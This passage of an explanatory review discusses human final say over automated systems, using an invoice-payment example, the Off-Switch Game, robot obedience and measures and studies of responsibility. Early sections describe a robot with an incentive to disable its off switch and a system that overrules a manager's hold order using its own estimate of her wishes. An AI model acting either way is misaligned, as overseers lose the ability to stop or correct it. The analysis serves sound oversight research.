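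Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look at final say from the machine's side and ask when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. It can also disable its off switch. Its designers have built it to maximise value for the person, but it is uncertain how much value, *U*, its proposed action has. The person, if rational, allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The robot's expected results are

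- act at once: E[*U*]
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the person: E[max(*U*, 0)]

The quantity max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the average result of acting or of switching off, so waiting is at least as good as either.

Suppose paying an invoice today saves the company 200 euros if it is genuine and loses 2,000 if it is forged, and the system estimates a 5 per cent chance of forgery. Paying at once is worth 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 90 euros on average. Waiting for a manager who always recognises a forgery is worth 0.95 × 200 = 190 euros, because she approves only the genuine invoices.

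A real manager makes mistakes. If she stops a share *q* of forged invoices and a share *f* of genuine ones, waiting is worth 190(1 − *f*) − 100(1 − *q*) euros, which exceeds 90 only if *q*/*f* is greater than 1.9. This is the same cost-weighted condition that applies to a right to overrule, since a loss ten times as large reduces the required ratio from 19 to 1.9. A machine that calculated correctly for its owner would therefore accept being overruled in exactly the cases where a well-informed owner would want the right to overrule it.

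The value of waiting comes from the machine's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell's group assumed that the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution. If the average is 100 euros, waiting for a perfectly rational person adds practically nothing when the standard deviation is 10, about 8 euros when it is 100, and about 76 euros when it is 300. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the resulting difficulty for designers, which is that a robot that is very certain and expects the person to act irrationally has little incentive to let itself be switched off, while a very uncertain robot leaves so much to the person that it is hardly useful. A very uncertain invoice system would refer all hundred invoices to the manager.

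The model leaves out the time and attention she spends on review, which matters when reading a file takes ten minutes. More seriously, it assumes that the designers have built a machine that pursues the person's interests and treats being switched off as evidence that it has misjudged them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a machine that does not treat being switched off this way is likely to have an incentive either to keep itself running or to switch itself off. The result therefore gives designers a goal, but it does not show that an existing system will let a person stop it.

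### When the person gives a bad order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows each order literally with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person values and then acts on that estimate. When the person is not perfectly rational, the second kind of robot can always do better. A robot that only follows orders repeats every mistake in them, so it can't perform better than the person who gives them.

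Suppose a manager has approved 49 invoices in a row from the same supplier and then clicks "hold" on the fiftieth, which looks just like the others. An obedient system holds it. A system that estimates her preferences may conclude that she clicked the wrong button and pay it anyway. If that conclusion is right, the supplier avoids a delay. But if she clicked "hold" because the supplier had just called to admit billing twice, the system has overruled her without the information she had.

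The second outcome is a particular danger because, as Milli and colleagues find, a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about obeys less often than it should. The invoice system's model doesn't include the phone call, so an order based on the call looks like an error. Adding irrelevant features to a model has the opposite effect and makes the robot more obedient. If the system also took account of the colour of the letterhead, it could more easily find a reason that fits her order and would follow it.

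Information is often missing in real work, and a system may not be able to tell a careless order from one based on facts it doesn't have. Milli and colleagues suggest a middle course in which robots sometimes depart from orders but tend to obey. The invoice system could more simply ask the reviewer whether she meant to hold the payment. The robot in the model had to either obey or disobey, but an office system can usually wait a minute for an answer.

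### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human to have the final say even if the system made fewer mistakes. One reason is legitimacy, the idea that certain decisions are acceptable only from someone with the standing to make them. A defendant might reasonably object to a prison sentence chosen by software, even after seeing proof that the software was more consistent than judges.

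Legitimacy is a strong reason to give the final say to judges and elected officials, whose standing comes from a public office. It is a weak reason for the invoice manager, whose authority to approve payments comes only from her company and gives her no special standing with suppliers. Legitimacy also requires that the person really decides. A judge who signed ninety out of a hundred recommendations without reading them would provide very little of the judgment that defendants are entitled to. Where people with the right standing have chosen the rules and can change them, it is debatable whether they must also approve every case.

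A more practical reason is contestability: people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, add facts and reach someone who can change the result. Having a human involved is not enough if that person can rarely change anything, as was the case with the bank staff who explained loan refusals.

A right of appeal can also work without a person approving every decision beforehand. If five suppliers a day dispute a held invoice, the manager can read all five files in fifty minutes. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone has a reason to report. A forger who has been paid will not complain, so a company that relied on appeals alone would miss its more expensive mistakes.

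The remaining reason to give a person the final say is that the system may have the wrong aims. A company measures accuracy against cases where it knows the right answer, so a system could score 95 per cent and still favour suppliers who use its vendor's software without the company noticing. A person with the power to stop the system provides some protection against this, which can be worth a loss of accuracy.

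Suppose the manager's overrulings lower accuracy from 95 to 94.15 per cent on 25,000 invoices a year. That adds about 212 errors, which cost 10,600 euros at 50 euros each. Suppose also that a system with the wrong aims would cost the company two million euros, and that she has an even chance of noticing in time. Giving her the final say is then worth the cost if the chance of such a fault is more than about 1 per cent a year. If she has only a one-in-fifty chance of noticing, the chance of a fault must be more than about 27 per cent a year.

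The argument therefore depends on whether the reviewer can detect the fault, and the résumé experiment suggested that this is hard for someone who sees one case at a time. Someone who monitors payments in bulk and can switch the system off is a better guard against wrong aims, and does not need to overrule individual payments. Because the switch is there in case the system has the wrong aims, it has to work without the system's cooperation.

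Human aims can be wrong too. The manager might approve invoices from a company she secretly owns, and giving her an unlimited final say would make the theft easier. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, even though machines exist to carry out people's wishes. They add that a machine can also be wrong to refuse, so operators should be able to override its refusal in some cases. The manager's employer could let the system block a suspicious payment and require a second person, with no connection to the supplier, to lift the block. This works because the payment can wait until tomorrow. But when a car or aircraft is seconds from a collision, refusing to act can be as dangerous as acting wrongly.

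## How much of the outcome does the reviewer cause?

A manager with the final say can stop any payment, but in practice she may change very few. Porter and colleagues' causation test shows only whether she was one of the causes of a payment. Other researchers have tried to measure how much she contributed, and two of their methods can give opposite answers about the same manager.

### Would a different choice have changed the result?

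Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure causal responsibility with counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A party that was not a cause scores 0. A party that was a cause scores

1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action became decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

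Suppose the company pays an invoice only if the system and the manager both approve it, and both approve a forgery. Either could have stopped the payment alone, so *N* is 0 and each scores 1. Now suppose that one approval is enough, and again both approve. The manager could not have stopped this payment alone. Her approval becomes decisive only if we imagine the system choosing "hold", so *N* is 1 and she scores 1/2, as does the system.

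The scores for the first payment add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same measure, warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. A company would need another rule to divide a loss of 40,000 euros between the two parties.

Timing also matters. If either approval is enough to send the money, and the system sends it at nine, the manager's approval at noon causes nothing. She scores 0 and the system scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same result for two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The child whose rock breaks the bottle scores 1/2, because the other child's rock would have broken it a moment later. The other child scores 0.

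They define a separate "degree of blame" as the responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. Suppose the manager has the deciding approval on an invoice that, as far as she can tell, has a 2 per cent chance of being forged. Her degree of blame for the loss is 0.02. If she ought to have noticed a new bank account that raised the chance to 50 per cent, her degree of blame is 0.5. Neither number measures moral blame, because the definition leaves out her intentions and the alternatives open to her.

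The counterfactual measure suits investigators, who usually know who did what, but it is less useful to system designers. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer object that it scores one known set of actions and one outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future cases. Simply averaging the scores would not help. In the invoice office, if every payment needs the manager's approval, she scores 1 for each payment she approves, whether she reads the file or clicks without looking.

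### Measuring influence over many decisions

Douer and Meyer's own measure is the share of the variation in final decisions that the system's output leaves unexplained. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in units called bits. Someone guessing the result of a fair coin toss faces one bit of uncertainty, and someone guessing a result that is already certain faces none. In general,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

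where *p* is the probability of each possible result and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them. For two results with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, *H* is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits.

For a system that makes recommendations, the reviewer's score is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the recommendation and *Z* is the final decision. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* of a clerk who knows only how often the office pays and holds. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty the clerk still has, on average, after seeing the recommendation.

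Suppose the system recommends "pay" and "hold" equally often and the manager disagrees with both equally often. The final decisions are then also evenly split, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If she agrees 80 per cent of the time, a clerk who has seen the recommendation still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the final decision, and her score is 0.72.

| How often the manager agrees | Her score |
|---|---|
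| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The score can be much higher than the percentage of decisions the manager changes. If she changes 5 per cent of the system's recommendations, she scores 0.29, because entropy rises steeply when a predictable result becomes slightly less predictable. The score also depends on the mix of cases. If the system recommends "pay" on 90 invoices out of a hundred, and she still changes 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation, her score rises to 0.49. Two offices with different mixes therefore can't compare their reviewers by this score alone.

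A manager who approves every recommendation unread scores 0 by this measure and 1 by the counterfactual one. Both scores are correct. A forged invoice would have gone unpaid if she had clicked "hold", and an investigator needs to know that. But whoever designs the approval process needs to know that the company could replace her with an automatic click and make the same payments.

She also has full authority to overrule the system, so her low score does not come from a responsibility-authority double bind. Douer and Meyer point out that a person's duties can exceed their causal contribution even when they have all the authority they need, because they may have few good reasons to overrule a much better informed system.

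### How ability determines the score

Douer and Meyer predict a reviewer's score from how well each party can tell cases apart. Suppose the manager forms an impression of how suspicious each invoice is. Forged invoices look more suspicious on average, but some genuine ones look more suspicious than some forgeries. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for forged and genuine invoices, measured in standard deviations. A person with a *d*′ of 0 is guessing. Among people who don't lean towards either answer, someone with a *d*′ of 1 is right 69 per cent of the time, and someone with a *d*′ of 2.3 is right 87 per cent of the time.

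The prediction assumes a rational reviewer who knows how reliable the system is and optimally combines its answer with her own impression. Douer and Meyer's worked example is an autonomous weapon whose operator decides whether to engage. One object in five is a real target, and each kind of error has the same weight for both parties.

| System's sensitivity relative to the reviewer's | Reviewer's score |
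|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than twice | Below 0.2 |
| More than three times | Close to 0 |

When both parties are poor judges, the reviewer scores higher because the system's answer gives her little reason to change her own.

The scores change if the system's designers and the reviewer weigh errors differently. When the system is three times as sensitive as the reviewer, a large enough difference between their thresholds raises her score from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. For example, a vendor might set the invoice system to hold anything slightly unusual. A rational manager who cared about paying suppliers on time would then overrule it often, even though it was much better than her at spotting forgeries.

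The calculation also assumes that the manager and the system rely on unrelated evidence. If they read the same file, a rational manager would presumably contribute less than the table shows.

In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each action or can only stop it, provided there is enough time. Real reviewers may well treat the two arrangements differently, since stopping an action takes effort and letting it proceed does not.

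### What people did in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students at Tel Aviv University who played factory inspectors. Each round, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of longer, "defective" items or shorter, "intact" ones. A coloured square showed the system's answer. Forty per cent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student received about 12 dollars, and a higher score improved their chances of winning about 29 more in a draw.

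The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap between the two groups of rectangles. These "weak" students had a *d*′ of 1, and the "accurate" ones had 2.3. Every student did a hundred rounds with a weak system and a hundred with an accurate one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3. Only the last fifty rounds with each system counted.

A second experiment gave 30 weak students two accurate systems. One was set to miss almost no defects, so it flagged about four in five items, and only about half of its flags were right.

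The table compares three quantities. The theoretical score is the score a rational person would have obtained, and the measured score applies the same formula to what students did. Felt responsibility is the average of three answers students gave, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had relied on themselves rather than the system.

| Student | System | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt responsibility |
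|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, but flags too much | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

The model predicted very well which groups would have more influence, with a correlation of 0.98 between the theoretical and measured averages. It was much worse at predicting how much influence weak students would have when they used an accurate system. According to the model, they should have followed the system almost always, but in both experiments their measured influence was more than three times the predicted value.

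The weak students' extra influence made the results worse. In the first experiment, they and the accurate system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, below the 2.3 the system reached alone. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square.

Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment students rated the accurate system's ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They knew it was better and still gave it too little weight, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did.

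A score close to the prediction can also hide a mistake. Students using the system that flagged too much responded to its flags about correctly, but they trusted it far too little when it called an item intact, even though it was right 99 per cent of the time in those cases.

Students felt more responsible when the measured scores were higher, but further analysis linked this feeling more closely to how good they thought the system was than to how much they had actually contributed. The students learned after every round whether they had been right, so a manager without that feedback may judge her contribution less accurately.

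People may also feel that they caused a result they could not have changed. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 online participants watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six actions, and a support system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Participants with a single choice felt less responsible, and less like a cause of the crash, than the others did. These feelings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six choices.

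Faas's group designed the last emergency to end in a crash whatever the participant did. No participant was responsible for that crash by the counterfactual measure, yet having a choice still made people feel more like a cause of it. Their ratings may partly reflect earlier crashes, since participants with one choice had fewer of them. Even so, a company could make reviewers feel responsible by offering them options that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

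### A control-room operator who scores zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to check an empty tank delays production, which costs 750 shekels on average.

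Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. But if the sensor gives an alert when an operator believes the tank still holds milk, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the tank is empty. Going to look would cost almost 750 shekels and avoid an expected loss of about 11, so the best policy is to clean after every alert. An operator who follows this policy adds nothing to the sensor's signal and scores 0. Most of the five employees the researchers questioned nevertheless held the operator fully responsible for one such loss.

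The score of 0 depends on which actions the researchers allowed. In one of their scenarios, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was away from the control room when the alert came. If reaching the supervisor had taken less than 11 shekels' worth of time, calling would have been worthwhile whenever the operator doubted an alert. The operator would then have sometimes acted differently from the sensor and scored slightly above 0. A low score may therefore be a reason to give the reviewer a quick way to get more information.

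### The coin-toss problem

A manager who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, 1. Her decisions don't depend on the recommendations, so seeing a recommendation doesn't help a clerk predict them. She has complete influence over the payments and makes them worse.

If "pay" and "hold" are again equally common, and the system is right on 90 per cent of each, several kinds of manager would score as follows.

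| What the manager does | Agrees with the system | Her score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation unread | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| Corrects half of the system's errors | 95% | 0.29 | 95% |
| Overrules 5% of recommendations at random | 95% | 0.29 | 86% |
| Corrects every error | 90% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0% | 0 | 10% |

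The score measures how much a reviewer's decisions vary independently of the system's recommendations. A careful reviewer and one who overrules at random can get the same score. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts her decision perfectly.

The coin-toss objection is weaker against the theoretical score, which assumes that the reviewer makes the best use of what she knows. Under that assumption, a high score means that she has something to add. But a company that calculated scores from its payment records would get the measured score, which doesn't assume this. The company would also have to find out how often she was right when she overruled the system, which is the test in the accuracy condition.

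A low score is ambiguous too. If a system were right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99 per cent of the time and score only 0.08. A manager who overruled one recommendation in a thousand would score about 0.01, whether that decision saved the company 50 euros or two million, because entropy does not depend on the stakes.

Douer and Meyer treat some causal responsibility as a requirement for meaningful human control. That is reasonable over a long enough period. If a manager follows 10,000 recommendations in a row, including several the company knows were wrong, her review protects nobody. But a high causal responsibility score is not enough to make review meaningful, because a reviewer who decides randomly or dishonestly can also get one.

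The formula also assumes that the system, the reviewer and the cases don't change during the period. Suppose the manager agrees 80 per cent of the time for six months, gets used to the software, and agrees 99 per cent of the time for the next six. Her scores for the two halves are 0.72 and 0.08. If the company pooled the data for the whole year, it would get 0.48, which describes neither half. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating a separate score for each stable period.

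This would reveal a change in how often she agrees, but it could miss a change in the system, because the formula doesn't account for which decisions were right. If the system's accuracy collapsed and the manager still agreed 99 per cent of the time, her score would stay at 0.08.

### Judging a single past decision

The Swiss bank UBS lost more than two billion dollars to unauthorised trading in 2011, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer use this case to ask whether people should always lose their jobs for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Many warning systems raise false alarms so often that ignoring a warning can be sensible.

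An average over many decisions can't settle such a case, so they propose two measures for a single event. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the second how reasonable the decision was, given everything the person knew.

In Douer and Meyer's worked example, applied here to an invoice, the system flags the invoice as forged and, judging by its record, has a 72 per cent chance of being right. The manager has strong evidence that the invoice is genuine, and on that evidence alone the chance of forgery would be 1 per cent. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives an 8 per cent chance of forgery. On the scale Douer and Meyer use, that is almost four times as far from the system's estimate as from hers, so they credit her with 79 per cent of the information.

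She pays, and the invoice turns out to be forged. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points, wrongly holding a genuine invoice costs 10, and paying a forged one costs 20. The expected values at the moment of decision were

pay: 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6

hold: 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4

The measure of reasonableness is

e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)

Paying was the best action, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The reviewer made the right decision, even though the payment went wrong and she supplied most of the information behind it.

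This partly solves the coin-toss problem. A manager who tosses coins will often make choices that the evidence does not support, and each of those will score badly. But if the coin happens to pick the better action, that decision scores 1, so the measure can reveal the coin-tossing only over a series of cases.

The measure of reasonableness also has a weakness, because its scores depend on the units used for value. In the example, holding the invoice scores almost 0 because it is worth 16 points less than paying. If the company recorded the same values in hundreds of points, the difference would be 0.16 and holding would score 0.85. Investigators would have to fix the scale before looking at any case, preferably using evidence about how competent reviewers choose. They would also have to reconstruct what the manager knew, since the payment record covers only what she did.

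### Would a person alone have avoided the error?

More recent models combine what a party caused with what it knew or should have known. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) pairs a causal model with an account of the agent's beliefs. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare what happened with what a person working alone would have done.

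They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. An error is avoidable if the person alone would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. They hold the person responsible only for inevitable errors in referred cases. Responsibility for all other errors, including inevitable ones in cases the system decided itself, goes to the AI system and whoever designed the rule for referring cases.

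That last rule assigns responsibility even though referring the case would have changed nothing, so it is no longer about causation. Qi and colleagues defend it by saying that a system should always consider whether asking for help might prevent a bad result. That makes it closer to role responsibility, and a software system's designers would have to bear the duty.

They tested the scheme on chest X-rays, which a system classified as pneumonia or normal. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable, and the system had referred only two of the inevitable ones. The scheme therefore attributes 156 errors to the system and its designers, and two to the person. But the "person" was a second, stronger image classifier, so the experiment shows how the scheme assigns errors but provides no evidence about how doctors behave.

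The scheme also handles over-deference poorly. Suppose the system refers an X-ray to a doctor with a wrong suggestion, and the doctor accepts the suggestion but would have read the X-ray correctly alone. The error counts as avoidable, so the formal definition assigns it to the system and the designer of the referral rule, even though the rule worked as intended and the doctor made the final decision. To identify such cases, a hospital would need to record what the doctor thought before seeing the suggestion.

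## Whom do people blame when a joint decision goes wrong?

Suppose the company has paid the forged invoice and lost 40,000 euros. The director, the manager's colleagues and perhaps a reporter want to know whose fault it was, and they will decide without calculating the manager's score on an entropy measure. Harm of this kind usually has several causes, and observers have to choose which one to treat as the cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) calls this a cause-selection problem. Psychologists mostly study it with vignettes, short written stories in which a person and an AI system together produce a bad result, and ask readers how responsible each one was.

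### When the system does more of the work

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a legal case. In every version, the final recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information and the outcome was inappropriate. The AI system's part differed:

- **Low involvement:** the system searched and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation.
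- **Moderate involvement:** the system wrote a recommendation with reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it.
- **High involvement:** the system did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| AI involvement | Reviewer's responsibility | AI system's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
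|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| High | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

About two-thirds of the fall in the reviewer's responsibility came between the low and moderate versions, even though the reviewer could still reject the recommendation in the moderate version. A formal right to overrule the system was apparently not enough to keep responsibility with the reviewer. The AI system's responsibility rose more than the reviewer's fell (2.77 points against 1.69), so participants were not dividing a fixed amount between the two.

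The vignettes described who held authority. Someone who reads that the reviewer "mainly checked" for procedural errors will naturally rate that reviewer's control as low, and may rate responsibility to match. The three versions also differed in the system's function, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Liu and Li screened 318 people and kept 300, but their incomplete records don't show whether they dropped any of the other 18 after assigning them a story. The gap between the low and high versions is almost two standard deviations, which is too large for 18 missing people to explain. But the participants were all aged 18 to 35 and had no legal expertise, so judges or older members of the public might respond differently.

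### When a machine takes a person's place

Other experiments keep the adviser's or partner's role the same but vary whether a person or a machine fills it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, did this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 recommending either the selfish or the generous choice. A separate sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, a judge could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person who had made it.

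On average, judges spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 points, about a fifth less, if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored generous advice. The punishment was almost the same whether the selfish advice came from a person (4.35) or from AI (4.33).

Judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the person who chose) to 100 (all on the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for an AI one. Judges therefore held the person who chose about two points more responsible when the adviser was an AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.0). Individual answers had a standard deviation of more than 25 points, so the effect is very small, and Leib's group treats the result as exploratory.

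Observers might excuse the invoice manager about as much for following the system's advice as for following a colleague's. But she made a mistake, whereas the people in this experiment chose to benefit themselves, and observers may be more willing to excuse a mistake when the adviser had seen more of the evidence.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found a larger shift in a military story. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, an experienced human in one version and an autonomous AI system in the other, instead bombs surrendering soldiers.

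People considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average responsibility of pilot and general together hardly changed, so the increase for the general seems to have roughly matched the decrease for the pilot. These ratings contradict a passage in the paper's discussion that describes commanders as partly excused when they work with a machine.

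Even so, the AI pilot's average blame rating was above the midpoint of the scale, clearly so in the United States and Germany but not in Japan. Kneer and Christen had first asked a separate question about causal responsibility, to discourage people from confusing causing the deaths with deserving blame for them.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that observers held a person more responsible for a joint failure when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, although both teams did identical tasks and nothing in the stories justified the difference.

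These results are compatible with Liu and Li's. Replacing a human colleague with an equally active machine can increase the blame on the remaining person, and then giving the machine more of the work can reduce that blame. If the company replaced a junior clerk with the invoice system, observers might blame the manager more for a forged payment. They might blame her less if the company later reduced her role to a formality.

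*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two studies of automated cars. In one, people blamed the machine less than the human when both had made a mistake. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment in which superiors were punished less when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to people.

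In Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), *Who's to Blame?*, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. This suggests that a story's details about who did something wrong may matter more than whether that party was a machine. In the vignette about the surrendering soldiers, for example, only the pilot clearly breaks a rule, and people had to judge the general for sending that kind of pilot.

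### Credit and blame for a tool

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system even when they call the system a tool. In the main experiment, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had right of way. The driver's AI assistant was either switched off, giving advice by voice, or giving advice through vibrations in the steering wheel. A follow-up with 194 people described a warning device that did not use AI.

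Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the assistant or device was on rather than off.

| Story | Driver | Assistant or device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants assigned responsibility to the AI assistant but not to the ordinary device. Whether the assistant spoke made no difference, so a human-like voice can't explain the result. Longin and colleagues conclude that the mere involvement of AI leads people to share out responsibility. That is plausible, but they tested the ordinary device in a separate experiment and only with the crash story. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. Their main analysis did not find this drop significant, although the confidence interval for the raw difference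 ran from about 6 to 29 points. People may therefore hold a driver slightly less responsible when any warning device is involved.

The assistant received far more credit for avoiding a crash than blame for failing to prevent one. Its rating was 68 points below the driver's when the cars collided, but the two ratings were about equal when they didn't. If people treat the invoice system the same way, it will get much of the credit in a year without forgeries, and the manager will get most of the blame for a forgery that gets through. An employer reviewing her performance should count the forgeries she stopped as well as the one she missed.

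### What reviewers feel about their own part

People who take part in a decision may judge it differently from observers. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all, and a support system could grey out some of the actions. The system made no errors in the first nine emergencies, so the action that would save the drone was always available. Participants felt less responsible only when the system left them a single action.

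The researchers describe a dilemma for designers. Removing dangerous options can make a system safer, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's actions and the outcome. Organisations employ overseers partly so that a person is genuinely responsible, and the restriction can defeat that purpose. At the extreme, the overseer becomes a scapegoat for decisions the software has already made.

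In the experiment, only participants with one available action made significantly better decisions than the others. When the options were cut from six to two, people still felt responsible, but safety did not measurably improve. Faas's group therefore asks whether the law should require human oversight when people improve nothing and safety depends on leaving them no real choice.

This result is a problem for the idea that feeling responsible will make reviewers more careful. The participants who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the system had in effect decided for them. That would change if the system made mistakes. A person offered only a wrong action would have to reject it, and participants rejected every action they were offered in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. The invoice manager would be in the same position if her screen offered only "pay" and she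 had to make a special request to do anything else.

It is unclear whether participants who felt less responsible held the AI system more responsible instead. According to the paper's abstract, the number of actions available to participants did not affect how responsible they considered the system or its developer. The results section reports the same for the developer, but it reports a significant difference for the system between participants with one action and those with six. If the abstract is right, participants with no choice felt less responsible but did not hold the system or its developer more responsible.

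Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. The managers may have expected a human adviser to take more of the blame, but by Leib and colleagues' own figures, the difference would be about two points in a hundred.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish adds that this can happen without anyone planning it.

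Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Other valves that should have let backup water through had been closed since a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

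The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Facing many alarms at once, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the story left out people with more control over the operators' working conditions. Designers had built a control room that gave misleading information, managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and regulators had paid little attention to how plants maintained their valves.

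The official response was less one-sided than the headlines. The presidential commission said the accident would have been minor without human failures, but it also described systemic problems and called for better control-room design. The headlines, reports and television documentary that Elish cites show that many people heard a story about operator error, but not how many believed it or how much they blamed the plant's owners.

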